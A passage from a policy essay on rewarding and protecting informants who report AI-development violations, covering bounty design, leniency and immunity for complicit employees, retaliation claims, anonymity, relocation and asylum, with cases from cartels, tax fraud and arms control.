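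A second objection is that people would create violations to collect the reward. If the whole fine goes to the informant, a violator can report himself, or ask a friend to do it, and get the money back. *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent* acknowledges this loophole, and Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* says the strategy can make sense "once". Hanson would pay no bounty when an offender turns himself in, and would reduce the fine instead. This prevents violators from collecting bounties by reporting themselves, but they could still ask a friend to report them.

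Insurance makes the loophole worse. A researcher could deliberately break the rule, let an accomplice prove it and split $1 million of the insurer's money. The insurer would have a strong reason to investigate, and it could make clients pay part of each fine. In the project's example of insurance against littering fines, the policy covers only 90% of the fine for a first offence. But a client who had to pay 10% of a $1 million fine would still gain if the accomplice handed over more than $100,000. Paying the informant well below the full fine would discourage this, but a gap between the reward and the fine makes blackmail profitable. No percentage removes both problems, so officials would still need to investigate suspicious claims.

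Insurers might also refuse to cover AI development at all. Supporters could reply that an activity no insurer will cover may be too dangerous to allow. That is reasonable if the law requires insurance only for work that might break a narrow ban. If the requirement covered AI research in general, a few cautious, unelected insurers could stop harmless projects. Many legal systems also restrict insurance for deliberate wrongdoing, so legislators would have to change those rules first.

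Insurance can't cover the largest harms. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values a human life at $10 million and multiplies this by 8.2 billion people. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would do about $82 billion of expected harm, without counting future generations. Dividing by a 50% chance of detection, as Hanson's formula requires, would give a fine of $164 billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would do $82 trillion of expected harm, which no company or insurer could pay.

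The project replies that deterrence doesn't require fines this large. Talented researchers have many other career options, and few would choose one where they expected repeated $1 million fines. Informants could file a new claim for each period the violation continued, so a company couldn't pay once and carry on in secret. In the extreme case, each person could owe $1 million a day.

This reply is convincing for an individual choosing between jobs, but weaker for a company or government that expects an enormous advantage from powerful AI and is willing to pay its staff's fines. Repeated fines could grow large enough to deter them too. At $1 million per person per day, a team of 100 would owe $3 billion after 30 days. But an insurer would be unlikely to cover that much, and without insurance the informant could collect only what the violators owned.

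Professional bounty hunters would struggle to recover their costs if the scheme succeeded in deterring violations. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled a market in which private regulators check whether AI companies develop their systems safely. The companies see how much a regulator has invested in detection before deciding how to behave. If the government pays only for violations caught, a good regulator deters unsafe behaviour, has no violations to catch and can't recover its costs. Regulators then stop investing, and companies go back to taking risks. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have detected.

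A bounty can work for employees, such as an engineer who happens to see a falsified test, because they already earn a salary. Auditors and inspectors who look for violations full-time need a steady income.

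## Should an informant who took part in the violation be immune?

A large award gives an engineer little reason to report a violation if she expects to go to prison for her part in it. Immunity that covers only the disclosure would not help her, because a prosecutor could still charge her for taking part.

This matters in AI because the people who know most about a violation may have carried it out. In a prohibited training run, somebody has to write the code, reserve the chips and keep the run out of the company's declarations. Somebody also has to write a false safety statement, probably with a colleague who supplied the real test results. Up to a third of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied were complicit in what they reported, and others like them may have stayed silent because they feared prosecution.

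Immunity is valuable only where the law punishes individuals. SB 53 fines developers, so an engineer who helped her company break it may face no penalty herself. Individuals can go to prison for fraud and export-control offences, and the draft treaties would have states punish banned research.

### How leniency works against cartels

Antitrust authorities have long relied on informants who took part in the violation. A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers, and often only its members can prove it exists. Under a leniency policy, the first member to confess and cooperate escapes punishment, while the others remain liable. In 1993 the US Justice Department made leniency automatic for qualifying companies that confess before an investigation begins, and extended it to their employees who admit their part and cooperate.

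Suppose the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering a cartel between two companies, each of which would then owe $100 million. Without leniency, staying silent costs each company $10 million on average. With leniency, if a company sees a 30% chance of its partner confessing first, staying silent has an expected cost of $37 million: $30 million from the possible confession and $7 million from the remaining risk of discovery. The company should confess unless it expects to earn more than that by keeping the cartel going. Its partner can do the same calculation, which makes a confession even more likely.

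A laboratory experiment summarised by Competition Policy International supports this account. Participants could form cartels and report each other. When the first to report got immunity, a high fine strongly deterred cartels even if the authorities had no chance of finding them on their own. This seemed to be because partners distrusted each other. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered more, and participants used low fines to punish partners who had broken the agreement. An AI law with low fines would therefore give people who took part in a violation little reason to try to report it before the others did.

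Outside the laboratory, *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) modelled how leniency should change the number of cartels that authorities discover, then tested the predictions against all the cartel charges US prosecutors brought over 20 years. Discoveries should jump when leniency begins if it improves detection, then fall below their old level if it also deters companies from forming cartels, because fewer cartels are left to find.

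In a hypothetical example, the authorities find ten of 100 cartels each year, a detection rate of 10%. If leniency raises the rate to 16%, they find 16 in the first year. If the number of cartels then falls to 50, they find eight. Miller's statistical tests on the real cases were consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

The study covers one country and one major reform, so another change in enforcement around the same time could have contributed to the pattern. European evidence is less encouraging. The European Commission introduced leniency in 1996, and data from 1990 to 2003 don't show that it made collusion harder, but the data end soon after an important revision of the policy in 2002.

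### Can leniency make violations cheaper?

Miller describes economic theory as ambiguous about leniency, mainly because leniency reduces the punishment a violator can expect. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance of an investigation that would end in a $100 million fine. Its expected fine is $20 million. If the authorities also accept confessions after the investigation has begun, and the company has an even chance of confessing first, the expected fine falls to $10 million. Leniency then increases deterrence only if it more than doubles the chance of an investigation.

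The same problem could arise with individuals. A researcher might join a prohibited project for a high salary, planning to confess if it looked likely to fail. The prospect of leniency would make her more willing to join. Legislators can reduce this risk by refusing immunity once an investigation has begun and by making informants return what they earned from the violation.

Leniency also depends on other enforcement. If an authority is so busy with confessions that it stops looking for violations itself, participants have less to fear from staying silent. An AI regulator that offered immunity would still need inspectors and chip monitoring.

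It is unclear how well the race to confess would work inside a single developer. The staff of an AI project may be friends who believe in what they are building, whereas a cartel's members are rival companies. But a project with dozens of participants has many more people who might confess than a cartel of two or three companies, and an employee who is about to leave has less reason to be loyal.

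### Prison and $104 million

Reward programmes can pay some people who took part in a violation, but they don't shield them from prosecution. Bradley Birkenfeld, who received the IRS's best-known award, was also prosecuted and imprisoned.

Birkenfeld worked for the Swiss bank UBS, which managed $20 billion for wealthy Americans and helped them evade taxes. He said he learned in 2005 that the bank's advice was illegal and reported it to the compliance office without success, according to The New York Times' *I.R.S. Awards $104 Million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a Whistle-Blower* (2012). In 2007 he went to the Justice Department, the Senate, the IRS and the SEC, according to Accounting Today's *UBS Whistleblower Secures 104 Million IRS Award*.

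Prosecutors said that Birkenfeld withheld information about his own dealings with his top client, the property developer Igor Olenicoff. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2008. In 2009 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison for helping a client evade $7.2 million in taxes, according to POGO's *IRS Awards Whistleblower 104 Million for Exposing Swiss Bank Tax Dodge*. ProgramBusiness' *Whistleblower Gets 104 Million in Tax Evasion Case* reports that even Kevin Downing, who represented the Justice Department at the sentencing, doubted that the government would have discovered the scheme without him.

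UBS itself avoided prosecution. It paid $780 million and agreed to name 4,450 American clients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IRS awards UBS whistleblower Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million* (2012). Birkenfeld entered prison in January 2010 and left on 1 August 2012. About six weeks later, his lawyers announced the $104 million award. ProgramBusiness reports that this was 26% of the $400 million in tax that UBS had paid the IRS. The IRS called his information exceptional. According to CFO, Birkenfeld said that the Justice Department had refused to regard him as a whistleblower and called him a "tipster".

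Birkenfeld's lawyers said the award showed that there was now a "safe and secure way to report tax fraud". That overstates how safe it was for their client, who spent 30 months in prison. ABA Journal's *Ex-Banker Birkenfeld Gets $104M for UBS Case Cooperation* notes that some observers had expected the sentence to discourage other whistleblowers. A few people might accept a prison term that long for $104 million, but an informant can't know beforehand that her award will be anywhere near that size.

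The case is weaker evidence for unconditional immunity than it looks. Prosecutors objected that Birkenfeld had concealed his dealings with Olenicoff, and an immunity agreement that required complete disclosure would not have protected him if he had still concealed them. But he might have been more open about them if prosecutors had first promised not to use his account against him. An AI whistleblower programme should therefore settle an informant's legal position before asking for a full confession.

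### What American prosecutors now offer

The Justice Department has since tried to make its treatment of such people more predictable. In April 2024 its Criminal Division began offering non-prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors promise not to charge someone who meets certain conditions. Argentieri explains in *Criminal Division's Voluntary Self-Disclosures Pilot Program for Individuals* that participants had to come forward before the department asked, report misconduct it didn't know about, and reveal everything they knew, including their own part. They also had to help prosecutors pursue people who were at least as culpable, give up their profits and compensate victims.

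The pilot excluded chief executives, chief financial officers and anyone who had organised or led the scheme. It covered offences such as foreign bribery, health-care fraud and fraud in federal contracts. An AI engineer might therefore have qualified if her employer had lied to a government customer, but not if it had only broken a safety rule. Argentieri, who then led the division, expected the offer to put pressure on companies too, because an employee might confess first.

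The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois, in Chicago, introduced a broader programme in May 2026. Under its *Individual Self-Disclosure Program* (2026), a person who confesses can receive immunity by letter, a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, or a lighter sentence. Prosecutors weigh her role, and being an organiser counts against her but doesn't automatically exclude her. Anonymous reports don't qualify, but a lawyer can describe the case before naming the client. The programme excludes anyone the office is already investigating, even if she doesn't know it. It also excludes national security offences that need approval from Washington, which could rule out some chip smuggling.

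A separate department-wide policy of March 2026 lets a company avoid prosecution if it reports itself, cooperates and corrects the problem, and there are no aggravating circumstances. According to Mondaq's *U.S. DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy*, a company can still qualify after a whistleblower has gone to the department if it reports within 120 days of receiving her internal complaint. The policy doesn't cover individuals, so an engineer who confesses to her manager could give her employer the information it needs to avoid prosecution and still be prosecuted herself.

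In October 2026 the head of the Justice Department's fraud division ordered new incentives for whistleblowers, including those "who participated in the criminal conduct", according to The National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*. Nineteen days later the Justice Department (2026) announced a programme that pays $10,000–30,000 when a tip about health-care or benefit fraud leads to criminal charges, which is much sooner than a share of a fine would be paid. However, the department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) excludes informants who actively participated in the fraud. The National Law Review's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Payouts Before Convictions* adds that prosecutors may make exceptions for minimal participants.

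The department's larger awards programme for corporate crime has a similar rule. Mondaq's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 2)* reports that the programme excludes people who directed, planned, initiated or knowingly profited from the crime, but can pay someone who was "plainly among the least culpable". The table shows how differently these programmes treat participants.

| Programme | How the informant's role affects eligibility | What a participant can receive |
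|---|---|---|
| Criminal Division pilot, 2024 | Excludes organisers and top executives | Non-prosecution agreement |
| Northern District of Illinois, 2026 | Prosecutors weigh her role; generally excludes elected officials and federal law enforcement officers | Immunity by letter, deferred or non-prosecution agreement, or lighter sentence |
| Corporate crime awards | Excludes all but minimal participants | Up to 30% of the first $100 million forfeited and 5% of the next $400 million |
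| Fraud awards, October 2026 | Excludes all but minimal participants | $10,000–30,000 |
| SEC | Can pay some participants | Award, which the SEC may reduce for culpability |
| FinCEN (proposed rule) | Excludes people convicted for their part | Award |

An engineer who played more than a minimal part in the violation might get protection from prosecution or money from the SEC, but no single programme in the table guarantees her both.

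### Use immunity and transactional immunity

An informant can be given use immunity or transactional immunity. Use immunity stops prosecutors from using her statements against her, and in American federal law it also covers evidence they find by following up those statements. They can still prosecute her with evidence they obtained independently. Transactional immunity stops them from prosecuting her for the offences it covers, whatever evidence they have.

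If an engineer admits under use immunity that she disguised a training run, prosecutors can still charge her later, but they can't rely on her confession or on server logs they found because of it. They could use the same logs if a colleague had already handed them over. Transactional immunity would protect her from prosecution wherever the evidence came from. It is more attractive to informants, but the government gives up more, since an informant who turns out to have led the scheme would also escape prosecution.

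In US federal cases, a prosecutor with approval from a senior Justice Department official can ask a court to order a witness to testify under use immunity. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1972, but prosecutors who later charge the witness must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. Some states give broader immunity. New York, for example, generally gives grand jury witnesses transactional immunity. Prosecutors can also grant immunity informally, in a letter whose wording determines the scope. None of these forms of immunity protects a witness who lies while testifying.

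A safety regulator can usually decide whether to seek its own civil penalties, but it can't promise immunity from criminal charges unless legislators give it that power. If legislators want people who took part in a violation to report it to an AI regulator, they should require the regulator to get a written decision on immunity from prosecutors before it asks for the informant's name. Otherwise, she could confess to the regulator and then be charged by prosecutors who hadn't agreed to immunity.

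### Would one country's promise bind another?

Even within the United States, the Chicago programme does not bind other federal prosecutors' offices, so an informant who received immunity there could in principle still face charges in San Francisco. Her lawyer would have to negotiate with both offices.

The gap is much wider between countries. If an engineer reports her government's secret training run to the United States, American prosecutors can promise not to charge her, but their promise has no force in her own country. Her government could arrest her when she returned or ask a third country to extradite her. *Article X* would ban criminal action in retaliation for her report but doesn't clearly protect her from charges over the run itself.

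A treaty could close this gap by requiring every member to honour any immunity an international agency grants. Governments might resist letting foreign officials excuse crimes under domestic law. A weaker clause would forbid members to use an informant's statements against her or extradite her for the conduct she reported. American law offers a partial precedent, because federal prosecutors can't use testimony that a state has compelled under a grant of immunity. But a government that had run a secret project could break this clause too, so an informant would still be safer abroad.

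How the offence is classified could also affect an informant's safety. The 1951 Refugee Convention excludes people from refugee status if there are serious reasons to think they have committed a crime against humanity. The MIRI team's draft includes the idea of putting deliberate attempts to build superintelligence in that category. If states did so, a researcher who confessed to working on a banned project might lose her claim to refugee status, unless the AI treaty made an exception for informants.

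### Which conditions should immunity carry?

Excluding organisers is the most common condition, and the reasons for it are strong. Without it, an executive could order a violation, profit from it and then testify against the staff who obeyed. But if everyone knows that the organiser can't get immunity, the other participants have less reason to fear that he will confess, which may make the group more stable. He may also be the only one with complete evidence. The Chicago programme allows a lighter sentence for someone who doesn't deserve full immunity, which seems better than offering the organiser nothing.

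Job titles are a poor guide to who organised an AI violation. A research lead may have planned the technical details of an illegal run without deciding that it should happen, while a junior executive may have ordered it. The legal test should therefore be who initiated the violation or pressured others to join.

Requiring full cooperation is easier to justify. Informants should disclose everything they know, preserve documents and testify if necessary. They should keep their immunity if the case fails for reasons outside their control, because otherwise they might feel pressure to exaggerate. The agreement should also allow for honest mistakes about technical details, since few engineers know everything about a large training run.

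A participant should receive a smaller award than someone who refused to take part and reported promptly. If an uninvolved engineer would receive 20% of a $50 million fine, or $10 million, the regulator might pay a participant 10%, or $5 million, and recover any bonus she earned from the violation. Banning awards to participants altogether would be simpler and might look fairer, but it would leave them with no compensation if reporting ruined their careers.

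Legislators also have to set a deadline for reporting. Refusing immunity once an investigation begins encourages prompt reporting, but an informant can't predict when that will happen. A fixed period, such as 60 days after she learns that the conduct is illegal, would be clearer, but it would create disputes about when she knew, and someone who missed the deadline might decide never to report. The law could offer full immunity during the 60 days and reduced punishment afterwards, but rule out full immunity once an investigation has begun.

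### An engineer who followed instructions

Suppose a future federal law makes it a crime to knowingly train a large model without declaring it. An engineer's manager tells her to split a training run into six jobs so that each appears below the threshold. She suspects this is illegal but does it, and the company pays her a $200,000 bonus. Another 24 people know enough to report the run.

If each of these people independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in any month, there is a 38% chance that at least one will report it that month, so the engineer has good reason to act quickly. Under a programme like the one in Chicago, her lawyer could describe the run and her part in it before revealing her name. Telling her manager first might prompt the company to report itself and blame her.

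Prosecutors would probably see her as less culpable than the manager, since he gave the order and she can testify against him. But she disguised the run and profited from it, so they could reasonably refuse full immunity and instead offer a non-prosecution agreement that required her to return the bonus and disclose any earlier runs she had disguised. If she left one out, she could lose the agreement, much as Birkenfeld got into trouble for staying silent about Olenicoff.

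If the company later paid a $100 million fine, a regulator with a 10–30% award scale could limit her award to the minimum, $10 million, because she took part in the violation. Under the Justice Department's rules for corporate crime awards, she would probably get nothing because she had knowingly profited.

Her lawyer should be wary of an offer limited to use immunity. The manager could make his own deal and testify that she had disguised the run, and prosecutors might then be able to convict her without using anything she had told them.

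## How can informants be kept safe at work and across borders?

Immunity may keep an engineer out of prison, but it won't stop her employer from firing her for reporting. If she is fired, she can bring a retaliation claim, though the record of such claims in other industries suggests that most employees shouldn't count on winning. If her own government threatens her, she may have to leave the country.

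### What happens to a retaliation claim

In the United States, many federal retaliation claims against private employers begin at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor. OSHA enforces the whistleblower provisions of 25 statutes. It would probably also receive claims under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, because the Act sends them to the Secretary of Labor. But in its 2027 budget request, OSHA proposes keeping only claims under its own workplace-safety statute and moving those under the other 24 statutes to a new Office of Civil Rights.

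The law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* describes the usual steps in handling a retaliation complaint. An investigator first checks whether the complaint meets the legal requirements, such as the filing deadline. The employer then gives its account, and the employee can reply. The investigator may interview witnesses, review documents and try to mediate a settlement before deciding whether there is reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated. Under laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley, OSHA can then order reinstatement. Either side can appeal to an administrative judge and then to a review board.

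Statutes differ in what the employee must prove, but many use a two-step test like the one in SB 53. As the law firm Paul, Weiss explains, she must show that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer must then show, usually by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report.

Courts still disagree about what "contributing factor" means. Trevor Murray, a bond strategist at UBS, sued the bank in 2012, alleging that it had fired him for complaining that traders were pressing him to slant his research. A jury found in his favour. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict because Murray had not proved that UBS intended to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that he didn't have to prove intent.

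The appeals court then threw out the verdict again. UBS had objected that the trial judge let jurors find for Murray if whistleblowing merely tended to affect dismissal decisions, according to the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025). The court agreed that his report had to "actually cause or help cause" his dismissal. Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025) reports that the ruling spared UBS $903,300 in damages and $1.77 million in legal bills. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in November 2025. Murray and UBS settled in March 2026, 14 years after he sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026).

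The dispute matters for AI because the AI Whistleblower Protection Act borrows its complaint procedure from the aviation statute that the test comes from. SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) notes that this test governs claims in a variety of industries. Suppose a developer fires an engineer two months after she reports a falsified test, in the same week that it lays off 50 other people. Under the stricter reading, she needs evidence that her report contributed to her firing, and the company holds most of that evidence. California's 90-day presumption of retaliation would help her more than a favourable definition of "contributing factor", because the company would have to explain the firing first.

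Ganz and Koch warn that when a safety researcher reports a dangerous test result, her employer may argue that she was only doing her job, so the report doesn't count as whistleblowing. They recommend that AI laws explicitly protect reports that employees make as part of their normal duties. Without such a rule, people hired to find dangers could have weaker protection than colleagues who find them by accident.

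### How often employees win, and how long it takes

OSHA's most recent detailed statistics run through fiscal 2023. The table compares all the claims OSHA completed that year with six years of claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, whose office-based claimants are probably more like employees of AI companies.

| Outcome | All statutes, fiscal 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, fiscal 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found retaliation | 23 (0.6%) | 9 (1.1%) |
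| The parties settled | 868 (23.8%) | 156 (19.4%) |
| OSHA dismissed the claim | 2,154 (59.0%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| The employee took the claim to court | 42 (1.2%) | 89 (11.1%) |
| The employee withdrew | 562 (15.4%) | 83 (10.3%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 803 |

The rate of findings against employers understates employees' success, since employers have good reason to settle the strongest claims. About a quarter of claimants in 2023 got a finding in their favour or a settlement. But the statistics don't show how much the settlements paid, and some may have been worth less than the employee's legal costs. When OSHA decided a Sarbanes-Oxley claim itself, it sided with the employee in about one case in 53. Some of the dismissed claims were surely weak, and some employees may have won on appeal.

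These figures also leave out complaints that OSHA never investigated. It received 14,125 complaints in fiscal 2025 and opened 3,352 cases. Many of the others belonged with a different agency, and OSHA has since redesigned its online form to redirect such complaints.

OSHA reports that its pending investigations were 151 days old on average in fiscal 2025, down from 187 a year earlier. That average covers only unfinished cases and falls whenever staff clear old ones, so it doesn't show how long an employee waits for a decision. The average time to close an investigation is more useful to someone planning a claim, though the available figure is older. It was 279 days in early 2020, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. The legal limit for workplace-safety claims is 90 days.

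Delays have been far worse in one western region, where the Labor Department's inspector general examined 75 investigations. FEDweek reports that 66 of them exceeded their legal time limits, by an average of 634 days. The inspector general attributed this partly to caseloads about twice the national average (Department of Labor OIG, 2021). OSHA's full-time whistleblower staff has since fallen from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey.

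An appeal adds time. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that administrative judges took about nine months on average in fiscal 2007, and that the review board took anywhere from 30 days to more than five years. At the 2020 pace, an engineer who went through an investigation and one appeal would wait about a year and a half. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let her go to court after 180 days, but court can take much longer, as it did in Murray's case.

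### Why winning may not repair a career

Heese and Pérez Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, used changes in unemployment insurance to test whether the cost of losing a job affects reporting. More generous benefits reduce the income employees lose if they are dismissed, without changing what they know or what the law forbids. They found that employees reported more workplace-safety problems to the regulator when benefits rose.

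This supports paying whistleblowers soon after a dismissal, though ordinary unemployment benefits are too small to matter to most AI engineers. California has paid at most $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks, for a total of $11,700. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which median pay for Anthropic engineers was about $557,000 a year, so the maximum benefit would replace about 2% of a year's pay.

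Employers' promises of protection may be less effective than they seem. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which explicit promises not to retaliate against whistleblowers had the opposite of the intended effect. One plausible reason is that such promises remind people of a danger they hadn't been thinking about. An experiment can't reproduce years of working for a company, and promises might be more convincing from a developer that had visibly protected earlier whistleblowers. Still, the result is a reason to prefer guarantees that don't depend on the employer.

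Back pay is harder to calculate when much of an engineer's pay is equity. Suppose she loses unvested shares worth $800,000, and the company's value triples before she wins her case. A court has to decide whether she lost $800,000 or $2.4 million, and if the company is private, the court has no daily share price to use. Ganz and Koch think existing case law probably lets employees recover lost equity, but that is hard for an engineer to rely on when most of her savings are at stake.

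An engineer who is reinstated after two years may find that the company has abandoned the systems she knew and that her manager still resents her. If she looks for work at other developers instead, hiring managers may know that she reported. But in Beri and Baker's sample of well-known cases, reporting had little or no effect on 23–40% of careers and improved 17–30%. Fame may have helped some of these people, and an engineer who reports confidentially won't have it.

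Foreign employees may have to leave the country before they can contest a dismissal. Someone on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave, whereas OSHA once needed 279 days to finish an investigation. Ganz and Koch propose letting such whistleblowers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported occurred. They also propose that courts order temporary reinstatement on a similar showing and keep the order in force while the employer appeals. These two measures may help a foreign engineer more than double back pay would, since she could stay in the country to pursue her claim.

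### How far anonymity protects an informant

Informants can protect themselves from retaliation by reporting anonymously. An informant can file through a lawyer who withholds her name, or through an online portal that lets officials ask her questions without learning who she is. Both methods also protect her from the authority's mistakes, since officials don't have her name to leak.

The contents of a report can still identify the informant. If eight people saw a test result and only two of them objected to it, the company has a short list of suspects, which it can narrow further with computer logs. When the American intelligence contractor Reality Winner sent a classified document to a news website in 2017, investigators found that only six people had printed it and that Winner, one of the six, had emailed the website from her work computer. She was one of two people in Beri and Baker's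 sample who sought anonymity and lost it.

An informant can reduce this risk by describing a document instead of sending it, and by waiting until more people know about the problem. But the regulator then gets weaker evidence or gets it later. The regulator can help by requesting a wide set of records in what looks like a routine inspection, so the company can't tell which file prompted the visit.

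Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove, because an employee normally has to show that her employer knew or suspected that she had reported. If the company guesses correctly and fires her for "poor performance", she may struggle to prove that it suspected her. Beri and Baker suggest that some whistleblowers reveal their names because retaliation against a known whistleblower is easier to see. As a middle course, an AI whistleblower office could give her lawyer a dated, sealed confirmation of the report, which she could open if the company dismissed her.

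Most people will need advice before they choose between these options. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, where Koch works, refers insiders to lawyers, some of whom charge nothing, and offers grants for legal defence. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. This could help an engineer judge whether a test result is alarming or normal, and stop a mistaken report before it harms anyone.

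Kesselheim and colleagues found that 13 of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers had stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. Beri and Baker think distress may lead some people to neglect their own safety. A whistleblower office could pay for a fixed number of confidential counselling sessions, which would cost little compared with an investigation. The counsellors would have to work separately from the investigators, so that an employer's lawyers couldn't easily use medical records to discredit the whistleblower as a witness.

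### Moving an informant to safety

Some informants need to move to another city or country. The US Witness Security Program, which the Marshals Service runs, gives witnesses and their families new identities, housing and money to live on. The Marshals say nobody who followed its rules has been killed. But the programme serves witnesses in serious criminal cases whose cooperation puts them in danger. An engineer whose report led only to a civil fine would probably not qualify, even if someone had threatened her.

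A new identity would also make it harder for a researcher to find work, because her degrees, publications and professional contacts are all in her old name. For someone facing threats from a company's associates, a move, a security system and police protection may be better than a new name. Full witness protection makes sense mainly when the danger comes from organised criminals, such as chip smugglers, or from a state.

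An informant abroad needs permission to enter the United States. Congress created the S visa in 1994 for people who help American authorities investigate crime or terrorism. It admits up to 200 informants a year in criminal cases and 50 in terrorism cases, plus close family. They can stay for up to three years, and those whose information contributes substantially to a case can become permanent residents.

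The caps are unlikely to be the main obstacle for AI informants. A law-enforcement agency has to sponsor an informant for an S visa. In a criminal case, she must have reliable information about a "criminal organization or enterprise", and officials must consider her presence essential to an investigation or prosecution. An engineer at a Taiwanese chip factory who exposed a smuggling network might meet this test. A researcher who revealed that a foreign government had broken an AI treaty could meet it only if the violation was also a crime that American prosecutors could pursue. Congress could solve this by adding a category for serious AI violations and letting the AI regulator sponsor informants.

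Another route in American law lets the Central Intelligence Agency help bring in up to 100 people a year, including family members, for national security reasons. It avoids many ordinary immigration rules and suits a valuable informant in immediate danger. But anyone who enters this way will look like a spy to her own government, whatever her reasons for reporting.

### Why an informant may not be a refugee

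Asylum law protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, but it doesn't list whistleblowing as a ground. If a country punishes everyone who reveals state secrets, another country may see an informant's prison sentence as ordinary punishment rather than persecution.

For a researcher seeking asylum, the best argument is usually that she faces persecution for her political opinion. In 2000 an American appeals court held that retaliation against someone who exposes government corruption can amount to political persecution. A researcher who reported a secret training run could argue that her report expressed opposition to her government's policy, particularly if officials had called her a traitor. The argument would be weaker if she had said she reported for the reward. It would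 be weaker still if the threat came from a private company, since she would have to show that her government couldn't or wouldn't protect her.

An informant generally has to leave her own country before she counts as a refugee, and ordinary asylum law doesn't oblige an embassy to shelter her. *Article X* would go further than ordinary asylum law by requiring states to offer her asylum or humanitarian protection whether or not she fits one of the five grounds for refugee status. States would have to write this duty into their immigration laws before the first informant arrived. Otherwise, her lawyer could spend years arguing about whether the treaty had changed those laws.

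The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme comes closest to combining payment with relocation. Congress created it in 1984 to reward information about terrorism, and it now also covers other threats, including some foreign cyberattacks and election interference. It has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people and can relocate informants and their families. After an informant revealed where Saddam Hussein's two sons were hiding in 2003, the programme paid him $30 million and the United States moved him out of Iraq.

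Under this model, the government pays rewards from its own funds rather than from a violator's fine, so it could reward a report about a state that no court can fine. The weakness is that the Secretary of State decides whether to pay and how much, and an informant can't sue for more. Someone deciding whether to betray a secret project would have to trust a foreign official's judgement with her life. If Congress extended the programme to AI violations, it could make the offer more credible by guaranteeing relocation for any informant whose information proved accurate and leaving only the size of the payment to the secretary.

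### What arms control has already tried

Asking citizens to report treaty violations is an idea almost as old as nuclear arms control. In *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), the industrial engineer Seymour Melman and colleagues proposed "inspection by the people", in which governments would tell their citizens that they had a duty to report secret weapons work to an international inspectorate. Around the same time, the analyst Lewis Bohn suggested questioning scientists and officials about what they knew, since a large secret programme would need many of them.

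The superpowers instead relied mainly on satellites and other technical means, and later on inspectors. They never really tested citizen reporting as a check on each other. Its supporters could poll people in democracies on whether they would report a violation, but nobody could learn how Soviet engineers would have answered if they believed they were safe. AI treaties would face the same uncertainty.

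Mordechai Vanunu's case shows what can happen without protection. Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, gave photographs and a description of its weapons work to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. An Israeli agent lured him from London to Rome, where others drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel still restricted his travel and contact with foreigners.

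Leaving Israel did not make Vanunu safe, and *Article X* would not have covered someone in his position. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the weapons work he revealed didn't violate it, and he told a newspaper instead of a government or an inspectorate. An AI treaty also would not bind a country that stayed outside it. Member states could still agree to protect informants from such countries while they are on member states' territory, with bodyguards if necessary, and to treat an abduction there as a serious breach of sovereignty.

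The closest test of relocation as a verification tool was in Iraq. UN Security Council Resolution 1441 of November 2002 gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi officials and scientists in private, inside or outside Iraq, and to arrange for them and their families to travel abroad. On paper, these powers were stronger than those in most AI proposals, because the Security Council had imposed them and the inspectors could choose where to hold the interviews.

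In practice, the inspectors took no scientists abroad for interviews before they left Iraq in March 2003. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, was reluctant to pressure scientists to leave and said his team was not a "defection agency". Many scientists also refused to speak privately even in Baghdad. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and only 10 had accepted on his terms.

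The refusals were easy to misread. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so a scientist who declined to talk may have feared for relatives who would stay behind, or feared saying something his government disliked. An AI inspectorate should therefore be cautious about treating a researcher's silence as evidence of a violation. It should also be careful with those who do talk, since some have strong reasons to say what their hosts want to hear, as the Iraqi defector known as Curveball did.

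An earlier Iraqi case shows the value of a defector and the danger of going home. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995 and talked to UN inspectors. His departure led Iraq to hand over a large collection of hidden documents. Six months later he returned on a promise of pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

### Would a state let its AI researchers leave?

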